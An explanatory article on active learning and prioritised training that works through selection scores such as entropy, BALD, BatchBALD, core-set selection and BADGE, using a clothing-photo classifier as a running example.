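# Active learning and prioritised training: choosing which examples a model should learn from next

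## Why the choice of the next training example matters

A machine learning model improves by training on examples, and most training runs shuffle the data and go through it in random order. Two families of methods choose the examples instead. Active learning picks which unlabelled examples people should label, so that the model needs fewer labels. Prioritised training picks which of the available examples or tasks are worth a training step. Both rank the candidates by a number called the selection score. Researchers have proposed many such scores, but it has been harder to show that any of them still beats random order when the comparison counts all the resources used.

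### A classifier of product photos

An online clothing shop might want software to sort product photos into coats, dresses and shirts. A photo together with its correct category is a labelled example. The model is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a photo and outputs a probability for each category.

The loss measures how badly the model did on one example. For a classifier it is usually $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct category. If the correct category is "coat", the loss is 0.02 when the model gives it a probability of 0.98 and 1.61 when the model gives it only 0.2.

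Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a gradient step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\theta$ are the parameters and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number.

Some arithmetic shows how hard a given photo pushes. The last layer of the network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities by $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $c$ is the correct category, the loss becomes $L = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its slope with respect to each score is

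$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The slope is the prediction minus the label. The gradient for the whole last layer, as Choi (2026) writes it in *CAPSkip*, is this list of differences multiplied by the photo's features, the numbers that the earlier layers pass up. For the easy coat, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the differences are (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), a vector of length 0.024. For a coat with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 they are (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1), of length 1.07. If the two photos have features of equal size, the misjudged coat moves the last layer about 44 times as far.

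In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of perhaps 128 examples, and one pass through all the data is called an epoch. The shop also holds back some labelled photos and never trains the model on them. The average loss on this held-out set estimates how well the model will do on next month's photos, which is what the shop cares about.

After a few epochs, most training photos are easy for the model. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* that training therefore spends most of its computation on examples the network already handles properly. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers and recorded each time an example went from correctly to wrongly classified. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, 31.3% of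 the training examples were never misclassified again once the network had learnt them, in any of five runs. On the simpler handwritten digits of MNIST, the share was 91.7%. When they retrained from scratch without the 30% of CIFAR-10 examples that were forgotten least, test accuracy stayed comparable, whereas removing examples at random quickly reduced it.

That result required first training a network on the full data to get the forgetting counts. Some of this compute can be avoided, because counts from a network that trained in two hours also worked for a larger one that needed eight.

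In Choi's experiment, the program chose examples while training a network, already trained on other pictures, to sort CIFAR-100 photos into a hundred categories. It ran every photo through the network but computed gradients for only about 35% of them, leaving out photos that the network classified correctly and whose combined effect on the last layer was small. After 103 epochs the average accuracy was 87.25%, the same as when all gradients were computed, and training took 58% as long. With three runs of each kind, a difference of half a percentage point in either direction remains possible.

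The shop should not simply train on the photos with the highest loss, because a photo of a shirt filed under "coat" also has a high loss, and its loss will stay high. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the network forgot the mislabelled photos most often. A low loss is fair evidence that the model has little left to learn from an example, but a high loss can come from either an instructive photo or label noise, meaning a wrong or inherently ambiguous label. Much of the difficulty in designing selection scores comes from telling these two apart.

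### Two scarce resources, three settings

How much any of this matters depends on what the shop is short of.

Training may be limited by a shortage of labels. Some labels are free, such as the spam flags people set in their own mailboxes, but others are very expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording, so one minute of speech needs nearly seven hours of a trained linguist's time. Marking the genes and diseases in biomedical articles often requires biologists with doctorates. In these cases, computing time matters less than labelling time, and each label the model didn't need wastes money.

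The shop may instead have more labelled data than it can use. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, consider data scraped from the web, where each picture comes with a label or caption and training often ends before the model has seen everything once. One of their test sets, Clothing-1M, is close to the shop's problem, with over a million clothing photos in 14 categories and scraped labels that are frequently wrong. Training steps and computation are scarce here, and buying more machines helps only up to a point, because splitting each batch over more of them brings rapidly diminishing returns. Skipping a photo does almost no harm, since there are always more.

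Combining these shortages with the kinds of data that people actually have gives three settings.

The standard setting for active learning is an unlabelled pool and human labellers. The shop might own 100,000 photos without categories and have the budget to label 2,000. The selection score cannot use a photo's label, because nobody has supplied it yet, so most scores measure how uncertain the model's prediction is.

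When a large stream of data already comes with labels or text, the model's loss can be computed for every candidate and used to score it. Mindermann and colleagues subtract the loss of a separately trained reference model on the same example. The difference, called the reducible loss, estimates how much of the loss training could remove.

The remaining setting has no labels. Suppose the shop trains a language model to write database queries, and a program runs each query and checks the result. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the program grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. The trainer chooses the next task using a score computed from the record of past attempts. A common score is the success variance, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the share of attempts that succeed; it peaks when half of them do. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) multiplies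 two quantities: how far the model's early grades fall short of the maximum, and how much the grades rise under training. Tasks that the model has nearly mastered get low scores, as do tasks on which it makes no progress. The paper presents the product as a proxy that takes little compute and does not claim that it is optimal.

### Who labels and who chooses

Writers in this field use the terms "human-in-the-loop" and "model-in-the-loop" loosely. A method is human-in-the-loop if people label or judge examples chosen for them while training goes on. It is model-in-the-loop if the model in training, or a helper model, takes part in choosing or eliciting the next examples. A method can be either, both or neither.

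If the shop picks 200 of the week's new photos at random every Monday, has its staff label them and continues training, the model plays no part in choosing them. The shop could instead train on a million scraped photos and use the model's own loss to decide which ones get a gradient step, without anyone labelling them.

On Dynabench, a web platform introduced in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), workers on the sentiment task take a sentence from a real review of a product or service and edit it until the model misjudges whether it is positive, negative or neutral. Other people then check that the intended answer is right. The model's mistakes determine which sentences are worth having, even though the model doesn't choose any itself. Such examples become harder to collect as models improve. In the later rounds of an earlier data set built the same way, crowd workers fooled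 the model in fewer than one attempt in ten.

Ordinary active learning also has both, which is one reason the terms blur. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) observes that human-in-the-loop work typically treats people as labelling oracles or sources of expert knowledge, while the system keeps control of the learning. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) sorts the methods by who controls the learning: the system in active learning, a human expert in machine teaching, and the two in close exchange in interactive learning. Real applications do not always fit one category. In software for outlining organs or tumours in medical images, the program may propose which part of an image to look at while the person decides where to mark it, as Sporring (2026) notes in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*. Sporring recommends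 recording who makes each choice instead of giving the whole system one name, which is more useful.

A language model can also label the chosen examples, alone or together with people. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that do this. They cost far less than human labelling, but language models introduce their own biases and inconsistent labels.

### The shared loop and the baseline

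Under all these differences the procedure is much the same:

1. Score the candidates with the current model.
2. Pick some of them, usually those with the highest scores.
3. Obtain labels for them, if they have none.
4. Train on them.
5. Score again with the updated model, and repeat until the budget runs out or the model stops improving.

Examples have to be scored again during training because the scores go out of date as the model learns. A photo that confused the model earlier may now be easy for it. But rescoring a million photos before every gradient step would take too much computation. Mindermann and colleagues, like Katharopoulos and Fleuret, instead draw a large random batch, score only that, and train on a smaller batch taken from it. In active learning, a label costs far more than a prediction, so it is practical to rank the whole pool.

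The baseline for every method is uniform sampling, which gives each of the $N$ examples the same chance, $1/N$. In practice this means shuffling the data and using each example once per epoch. Uniform sampling is harder to beat than it sounds, because it needs no scoring and the gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the gradient over the whole data set. Choosing examples destroys that second property. A model trained mainly on strange photos is fitted to a stranger mix of photos than the shop will give it.

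Katharopoulos and Fleuret correct this with weights. If the program draws example $i$ with probability $p_i$, it multiplies the gradient $g_i$ by $w_i = 1/(N p_i)$. The average weighted gradient is then $\sum_i p_i w_i g_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i g_i$, just as under uniform sampling, and a photo drawn five times as often counts a fifth as much each time. The correction works only if every example has some chance of being drawn. A method that always takes the top-ranked examples gives the others no chance, so it trains on a different mixture of data and relies on that mixture being better.

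Researchers usually compare selection methods using a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of the scarce resource used. Settles gives an example in which models sort newsgroup messages into baseball and hockey. After 30 new labels, the model that chose its own examples was 81% accurate, compared with 73% for the model given random examples, and it remained more accurate over the first hundred labels.

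Which training method looks better can depend on how training effort is measured. Choi's method tied with ordinary training at an equal number of epochs. At equal running time, when ordinary training completed only 59 epochs, Choi's method led by 0.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.42. But Choi also ran a control that dropped photos at random and gave the remaining ones more weight. Adjusted for running time, the method's advantage over that control was 0.24 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.61. The three runs therefore did not show that choosing carefully which photos to skip was better than skipping them at random. Counting labels needs similar care, since fewer labels mean less human work only if each takes about as long as before.

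### Origins

Statisticians worked on the problem first. The statistician Kirstine Smith founded optimal experimental design in the 1910s. It is the study of which measurements to take so that the estimates vary as little as possible; a worse design needs more experiments for the same precision. In computer science, Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that identify an unknown concept by asking questions, including whether a given item belongs to it. Questions that a program invents can confuse the person who has to answer them. Settles reports that when Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, many of the images their network generated contained no recognisable symbol.

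Choosing among real unlabelled examples avoids this difficulty, and Atlas, Cohn and colleagues did so around 1990 in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*. They trained two networks on the same data, pushing one to give as few positive answers as the data allowed and the other to give as many as possible, and then took new examples from the region where the two disagreed. In a test of predicting whether a power system was running safely, training on 3,000 random examples gave an error of 0.86%, while training on 1,500 random and 1,500 chosen examples gave 0.56%.

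Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, explained why random examples become less useful as labels accumulate. A new example can rule out some of the classifiers that fit every label so far only if those classifiers disagree on it, and the chance that they disagree on a random example shrinks towards zero. The argument assumes that the labels contain no errors. They also warned against the shortcut of requesting labels for examples to which a single network gives a middling probability, because networks tend to become overconfident in regions where they have seen no data.

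## Asking for labels where the model is unsure

The shop with 100,000 unlabelled photos and money for 2,000 labels can rank the photos only by the current model's predictions. With the oldest selection scores, the shop treats the predicted probabilities as accurate and has its staff label the photos with the least certain predictions.

### Three scores for one prediction

The predicted probabilities, in descending order, are $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots$. Three scores are in common use, and *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands* (Chang, Shi and Zang, 2026) cites Lewis and Gale (1994) for all of them.

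Least confidence is $1 - p_1$, the probability that the model's best guess is wrong, going by the model's own numbers. Margin is $p_1 - p_2$, the gap between the best guess and the runner-up. A small margin means an unsure model, so the staff get the photos with the lowest margins. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

It is 0 bits when one category has all the probability. With three categories it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each has a third.

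The scores can disagree. Take a belted raincoat and a poncho:

| Photo | Coat | Dress | Shirt | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 bits |
| Poncho | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 1.52 bits |

Least confidence and entropy rank the poncho first, and margin ranks the raincoat first. If the poncho's probabilities were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 instead, its least-confidence score would fall to 0.45 and the raincoat would rank first on that measure. The poncho's entropy would be 1.44 bits, which would still rank it first on entropy.

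With only two categories, the three scores always rank examples in the same order, but with many categories their rankings can differ widely. Suppose a model with 1,000 categories gives 0.7 to its best guess for one photo and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the rest. The entropy is 3.9 bits, against 1 bit for a second photo that the model splits evenly between two categories, although the model is probably right about the first photo and can't choose between the two categories for the second. Margin is the more sensible score if only the top category matters.

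### Doubt that a label can remove

Some garments are halfway between a shirt and a dress, and the staff will never agree on how to label them. A well-trained model should give a photo of one 50% for shirt and 50% for dress, however many labels the shop buys. This is label noise, which many papers call aleatoric uncertainty. The model might also give a kimono the same probabilities because it has never seen one, and in that case a single label could remove the uncertainty. This second kind is epistemic uncertainty. All three scores rate the two photos equally because they depend only on the predicted probabilities.

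Telling them apart takes several models that all fit the labels collected so far, in other words a committee. Suppose that for the shirt-dress every member gives "dress" a probability of 50%. For the kimono, half of the members give "dress" 99% and the other half give it 1%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, with an entropy of 1 bit. The members' own entropies differ, though. Each member is 1 bit unsure about the shirt-dress, but for the kimono each has an entropy of only

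$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 = 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

Subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of the average leaves 0 bits for the shirt-dress and 0.92 bits for the kimono.

This difference is more than a convenient contrast. It equals the amount that the label is expected to reveal about the model. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $D$ for the labelled data. The posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, is the probability of each setting of the parameters given those data, and the committee is a sample from it. The best photo $x$ to label next is the one whose label $y$ should shrink the uncertainty about $\theta$ most:

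$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, D]\big].$$

The formula averages over the possible labels because nobody knows the label yet. *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (MacKay, 1992) proposed choosing data by criteria of this form. To compute them, the shop would have to update its model for every pairing of a photo with a possible label, 300,000 times in all, and work out an entropy over millions of parameters each time. To avoid this kind of computation, MacKay and others approximated the posterior.

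Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid most of this work by turning the formula round. The joint uncertainty about $\theta$ and $y$ can be added up in either order, so $H[\theta] + H[y \mid \theta] = H[y] + H[\theta \mid y]$. Moving two terms across gives $H[\theta] - H[\theta \mid y] = H[y] - H[y \mid \theta]$, and the score becomes

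$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big].$$

This is the subtraction from the committee example. Statisticians call it the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). The method needs only predictions to compute entropies over three categories, and it updates the model once per round.

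The two forms give the same score for the kimono. If its committee is treated as two candidate models, each with probability 0.5, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. If the staff answer "dress", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the model that gave "dress" 99% from 0.5 to 0.99, leaving 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The other answer leaves the same amount, so the label removes 0.92 bits either way. Both models made the same prediction for the shirt-dress, so its label gives no information about which model is right. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a project that used BALD to choose galaxies for labelling, describes what the score selects for as "confident disagreement" between possible models.

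Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, is an older method related to BALD. It draws a committee from the models that fit every label so far and picks the example on which their votes are most evenly split. Like Atlas and Cohn's selective sampling, it looks for labels that rule models out. But a vote ignores each model's confidence. If half the members give "dress" 51% and half give it 49%, the vote is tied, while the mutual information is 0.0003 bits.

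Houlsby and colleagues tested the difference on artificial data with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Choosing by entropy and choosing by votes both did badly, since they kept selecting points whose labels were random. On several of their real data sets, entropy did as well as BALD. They take this to mean that those data sets contain little noise, which seems right. It also means that keeping a committee is worth the extra work only if the pool contains many examples like the shirt-dress.

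Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin, adding 100 images at a time. After four rounds of BALD, the network did better than one trained on the entire pool. They suggest that BALD had avoided similar-looking images with contradictory labels, which is plausible, but they did not test this. The result is tentative because there were only 200 test images and the results varied widely between two random splits of the data.

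### Committees from a single network

Training normally produces one network with one setting of its parameters. With only one setting, the two terms of BALD are equal, so every photo scores zero.

A single network's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether a photo is unfamiliar, because of the overconfidence that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner warned about. With two categories, the probability of "coat" is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two raw scores, which the last layer computes as a weighted sum of the photo's features. Suppose an ordinary coat has $d = 2$ and so a probability of 0.88. An odd photo whose features point the same way but are twice as strong has $d = 4$ and a probability of 0.98. If they are four times as strong, the probability is 0.9997, even if no training photo looked anything like this one. Separately trained networks tend to agree close to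 the training data and to extrapolate differently away from it, so comparing their predictions can reveal false confidence that isn't visible in the output of one network.

An obvious way to get a committee is to train an ensemble, which is several networks with different random starting points. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as one network in every round. *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (2020) lists two alternatives: Bayesian neural networks, which store a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single number, and dropout, which the paper uses.

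Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, originally to keep the network from memorising its data. Gal and colleagues leave it on when the network makes predictions. Each pass then uses a different random part of the network and gives a slightly different answer, and the program treats $T$ passes as $T$ committee members. If $p^t_c$ is the probability of category $c$ on pass $t$ and $\bar p_c$ is the average over the passes, the BALD score is approximately

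$$-\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_c p^t_c \log p^t_c.$$

The justification comes from Gal and Ghahramani's earlier argument that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, so the random sub-networks behave like draws from an approximate posterior. In the 2017 experiments on handwritten digits, networks chose better examples with dropout left on than with it switched off, with each of three ranking scores. One of these scores, least confidence computed on the averaged prediction, slightly outperformed BALD on the clean digit images but was useless on the melanoma images, where it gave every image in the pool the same value.

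Dropout committees take little compute, but they may lack variety. All the passes come from one trained network and may represent only one of several explanations that fit the labels. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) calls this problem "mode collapse" and combines dropout with ensembles, running dropout passes through each member of an ensemble.

A committee can also be too varied. If it contained every network that fits the labels, some member would disagree with the rest on almost any photo, since neural networks are flexible enough to fit nearly any set of labels. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, point out that classical disagreement methods request a label for every example when applied to such networks. A useful committee has to contain probable models, and judging how probable each one is requires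 assumptions that the labels don't settle.

### Why the top 100 make a poor batch

BALD's derivation assumes that labels arrive one at a time and that the model is updated after each, which is rarely practical. Each melanoma experiment took Gal and colleagues 20 hours even with 100 images per round, and one extra label barely changes a large network. So the program usually selects the 100 photos with the highest scores and sends them for labelling together.

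Suppose the studio photographed the kimono 100 times from slightly different angles. All 100 photos get nearly the same high score and fill the batch, so the shop pays for 100 labels when one would have been enough.

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) created a pool of near-copies by including each MNIST training image three times with a little random noise added. Labelling the ten images with the highest BALD scores each round then gave worse results than choosing at random, and adding more copies made the results worse still. Uniform sampling avoids this problem because it draws from each group of near-copies only in proportion to the group's size.

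Better estimates of uncertainty would not have helped. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) tested a method that used the hidden labels to calculate the network's actual loss on each unlabelled image, then chose images with probability proportional to that loss. Random choice still did better on ordinary image sets. When the chosen images were plotted by similarity, large regions of the pool contained none. The method failed because it scored each example as though it were the only one in the batch. Three well-known methods fix this in different ways.

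### Core-set selection: cover the pool

Sener and Savarese do not use uncertainty. They look for a core-set, a small subset of the pool such that a model trained on it does about as well on the whole pool as on the subset.

The method measures the distance between two photos as the distance between their features in the network's last hidden layer. The covering radius $\delta$ is the largest distance from any photo in the pool to its nearest labelled photo. If the network fits its labelled photos perfectly, and both its loss and the true category probabilities change only gradually with distance, then the average loss over the pool is provably at most a constant times $\delta$, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so a new label lowers the bound only if it reduces $\delta$. Labelling a near-copy of a labelled photo therefore doesn't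 help.

Finding the subset with the smallest possible radius is computationally intractable in general, but a greedy procedure gets within a factor of two:

1. For each unlabelled photo, find the distance to its nearest labelled photo.
2. Pick the photo for which this distance is greatest, and count it as labelled.
3. Update the distances and repeat until the batch is full.

If five photos lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, and only the one at 0 has a label, the procedure picks the photo at 10 and then the one at 5. Every photo is then within 1 of a labelled one.

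Sener and Savarese improve on the greedy answer with an exact optimiser, which brought a small gain in accuracy. Choosing 5,000 images from a data set of 50,000 took about six minutes in total, including two seconds for the greedy step.

The method ignores how hard the model finds each photo, so it picks remote but easy photos as readily as remote and confusing ones. The bound also loosens as the number of categories grows, and the method helped less on CIFAR-100 than on tasks with ten categories. Above all, the method depends on good features. Ash and colleagues found that core-set selection often did worse than random choice on complex images when the network had no convolutional layers, which are designed for pictures. In such a network, the distance between two photos in feature space is a poor indicator of whether they show the same thing.

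### BatchBALD: score the batch as a whole

Kirsch and colleagues still use mutual information, but compute it jointly for all the labels in a batch, as $I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, \theta)$, where $b$ is the batch size. BALD adds up the individual scores in a batch, so it counts shared information more than once.

For the kimono committee, one photo is worth 0.92 bits, so BALD values two near-identical photos at 1.84 bits. The two labels are independent given either half of the committee. Averaged over both halves, the labels are both "dress" with probability 0.49, both "not dress" with probability 0.49, and mixed with probability 0.01 for each order. Their joint entropy is 1.14 bits. Subtracting the members' own uncertainty of 0.16 bits leaves 0.98 bits, so the second photo adds only 0.06.

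Suppose a photo of a cape splits the committee along different lines, so that a member's judgement of the kimono doesn't help predict its judgement of the cape. The members are also less sure about the cape, with half giving 90% and half 10%. Scored alone, the cape gets 0.53 bits, well below the duplicate kimono's 0.92. In a batch that already contains a kimono, the cape still adds 0.53 bits, which is more than the duplicate would add, so BatchBALD picks the cape.

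The algorithm builds its batch one photo at a time, starting with the highest-scoring photo. At each step, it adds whichever remaining photo gives the batch the most joint information. Because each addition brings diminishing returns, a theorem guarantees that the finished batch has at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. This information is measured using the committee, so if the committee is poor, a batch can meet the guarantee and still teach the network little.

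BatchBALD had no difficulty with the triplicated digits. On ordinary MNIST with ten images per round, it reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for BALD. On EMNIST, a harder set of handwritten letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random choice, while BALD failed to do so even with five images per round because it neglected some of the 47 classes.

BatchBALD's computation grows quickly with the batch size because the joint entropy covers every combination of labels. Ten photos with ten categories have ten billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues compute the joint entropy exactly for about the first four photos and then estimate it from 10,000 sampled combinations. Accuracy slipped a little at 40 images per round, possibly because of noise in that estimate. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) replaces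 the joint calculation with Large BatchBALD, an approximation that needs less computation, to handle larger batches.

### BADGE: sample from the gradients

Ash and colleagues aimed to combine uncertainty with variety using one ordinary network and no settings to tune. Avoiding tuning matters more in active learning than elsewhere because changing a setting changes which photos the method selects, so every trial run requires more labels. Their method, BADGE (batch active learning by diverse gradient embeddings), measures how much a photo would change the network if the staff labelled it.

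It uses the last-layer gradient (prediction minus label, multiplied by the photo's features), with the network's own best guess in place of the missing label. For the raincoat, the differences are (−0.50, 0.48, 0.02), a vector of length 0.69. For the poncho they are (−0.52, 0.27, 0.25), of length 0.64, against 0.024 for the easy coat of the earlier example. Unsure predictions therefore produce long gradients. The guess also errs on the safe side. For any label $y$ the squared length is

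$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y\Big)\lVert z \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of features. This is smallest when $y$ is the most probable category, so the true label can only produce a gradient as long or longer. If the raincoat turned out to be a shirt, the length would be 1.20.

A round of BADGE then runs as follows:

1. Compute this gradient for every unlabelled photo, using the network's best guess as the label.
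2. Pick one photo at random.
3. Pick each further photo with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already picked.
4. When the batch is full, have the staff label it, and train the network again from scratch.

Near-copies have almost the same gradient. A photo whose gradient is 0.02 away from that of a photo already in the batch is about 1,200 times less likely to be picked next than one whose gradient is 0.7 away. Few photos with confident predictions are picked, because their gradients are all close to zero and so close to one another.

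Ash and colleagues compared seven methods across three network designs, seven data sets and batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Core-set selection often led in the early rounds and the uncertainty scores later, while BADGE roughly matched whichever was ahead. The plain margin score was as good as BADGE with batches of 100 and 1,000 but fell behind with batches of 10,000. A shop that labels 100 photos at a time may need only the margin score.

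BADGE does not distinguish doubt that more labels would resolve from doubt that they would not, so the shirt-dress has a long gradient in every round, however many similar garments the staff have already labelled. The method is also affected by the single network's overconfidence. A strange photo that the network misclassifies with 99.97% certainty has a gradient close to zero. Each gradient has one block of numbers per category, so with 1,000 categories and 512 features, storing the full gradients for 100,000 photos takes about 200 gigabytes.

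### Starting with almost no labels

All of these methods except the first round of core-set selection need a model that has already learnt something, and at the start there isn't one. This is called the cold-start problem. Suppose the shop's first 20 labels happen to include no shirts. The network learns to classify every photo as a coat or a dress, and the photos it is uncertain about are those on the border between the two. It confidently classifies shirts that look clearly more like dresses as dresses, so they get low uncertainty scores and aren't chosen for labelling. The network can keep making this mistake for several rounds.

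The usual way to handle a cold start is to choose the first examples at random. Houlsby and colleagues recommend this because BALD's first few choices were poor in some data sets, and Ash's experiments with BADGE began with 100 random examples. Core-set selection led early in those experiments, which may be because covering the pool is useful even before the model's predictions are. However, BatchBALD still beat random choice on EMNIST when Kirsch and colleagues let a network with random parameters choose the first batch.

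Newer remedies obtain some knowledge before people label anything. For text, *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) uses a language model trained on unlabelled text. Xia and colleagues describe methods in which a large language model labels the first examples or writes them itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DALL*, start from rough rules that people set up without programming. For the shop, a rule might label a photo "dress" whenever the product title contains the word. The rules label items with little effort, but many of the labels are wrong. The system then sends people the items on which the model is least confident and the rules contradict each other most, so the rules serve as a kind of committee.

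### Outliers, alone and in groups

A photo of a lens cap that got into the pool by mistake is unlike any garment, so the model may well be unsure about it and the committee may disagree, but next month's photos will contain no lens caps. BALD can't take this into account, because it measures information about the parameters and counts a bit of information about lens caps the same as a bit about coats. Houlsby and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that one often doesn't know in advance how the model will be tested, and that methods aimed directly at future errors need far more computation and must know the test examples. But Kirsch and colleagues warn that neither BALD nor BatchBALD works well when some categories are much more common than others, because both are meant to learn about all classes equally.

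Density weighting is the standard correction for outliers. It multiplies a photo's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. A photo of a lens cap with an entropy of 1.5 and an average similarity of 0.05 scores 0.08. A fairly ambiguous coat with an entropy of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.36 and goes first. Core-set selection needs a correction even more, because it picks the photo farthest from everything else. Sener and Savarese let their optimiser leave up to one photo in 10,000 uncovered.

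An example can be worth labelling even if it is rare. Chang and colleagues wanted to find dialect expressions in 11,177 messages from customers of a Chinese power company. These expressions occurred only two or three times each, so the usual measure of density barely distinguished between them. They replaced it with a measure of how strongly the words in an expression are associated.

Density weighting also fails if the outliers come in large groups. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods, including least confidence, entropy, BALD and core-set selection, on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four data sets, the methods did little or no better than random choice. They still failed to beat it when the models began with 200,000 labelled questions, so a cold start was not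 the reason.

To find out why active learning had lost its advantage, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded each model's confidence in the right answer during training, and how much that confidence varied. Confidence stayed low throughout on large groups of questions. Some required the model to read writing in the picture, some needed outside knowledge ("What does the symbol on the blanket mean?"), and some had several acceptable answers ("What is on the shelf?"). The models could not learn these questions, but least confidence and BALD tended to select them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed these questions from the pool, active learning regained its advantage, which grew as they removed more.

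Such cases blur the line between epistemic uncertainty and label noise. A model that could read the writing in a picture would get the answer right, so the label itself is not noisy. But to a model that can't read, the answer looks random, and a committee of such models can still disagree about it after thousands of labels. BALD treats that disagreement as a sign that a label would help. The training record that exposed the problem can't be used to choose what to label, because producing it requires the right answer to every question in the pool.

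## How many labels a good choice can save

If every example is learnable and every label is correct, a model can need far fewer labels when we choose which examples to label. The simplest such problem has one unknown number.

### Ten labels instead of two thousand

Suppose the shop calls a shirt short-sleeved if its sleeve covers less than some cut-off fraction of the arm, and long-sleeved otherwise. The fraction covered is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across its shirts. The shop wants to locate the cut-off to within 0.001, so that it misfiles at most one shirt in a thousand.

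If the staff label $n$ shirts at random, the cut-off must lie between the longest sleeve they called short and the shortest they called long. The nearest labelled shirt on each side is about $1/n$ away, so this gap averages $2/n$, and narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 labels. Most of these labels are wasted, because once the gap is down to 0.01, 99 random shirts in 100 fall outside it, and the earlier labels already determine whether those are short or long.

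Binary search wastes none:

1. Sort the unlabelled shirts by sleeve length.
2. Have the staff label the middle one.
3. If they call it long-sleeved, the cut-off is below it; if short-sleeved, above. Drop the half that can't contain the cut-off.
4. Repeat with the remaining half.

Each chosen label halves the gap, so after $k$ labels it is $1/2^k$. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten labels bring it below one in a thousand. With random labelling, halving the gap requires doubling the total number of labels. A precision of one in a million takes 20 chosen labels or two million random ones. In general, a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen labels or a number of random labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

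No method can do better than binary search here, because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit and identifying one of 1,000 possible positions takes about ten. BALD would choose the same shirts, because the middle shirt splits the remaining cut-offs evenly.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts from this example, and *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) still calls it canonical. The shop needs fewer labels but as many photos as before, because the pool must contain shirts close to the cut-off.

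### Rare categories

The saving can vanish in Dasgupta's next example, which is only slightly more complicated. The data lie on a circle, like colours on a colour wheel, and a straight line across the circle cuts off one arc. Suppose the shop wants to find garments in a shade it calls sage, which occupies an unknown arc containing one garment in a thousand.

The wheel divides into 1,000 arcs of that size, and any of them could be sage. When the staff label a garment "not sage", they rule out only its arc. Even with the best possible choice of garments, they must label about 500 to have a 50% chance of finding the right arc. With random choice, they must label about 690.

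If a tenth of all garments were sage, labelling at random would turn up a sage garment after about ten tries. Two binary searches, one for each end of the arc, would then take about ten labels each. So the same kind of classifier on the same data needs about 30 labels or many hundreds, depending on how rare the category is. In practice, someone can often find the first sage garment by typing "sage" into the product search, which leaves only the binary searches.

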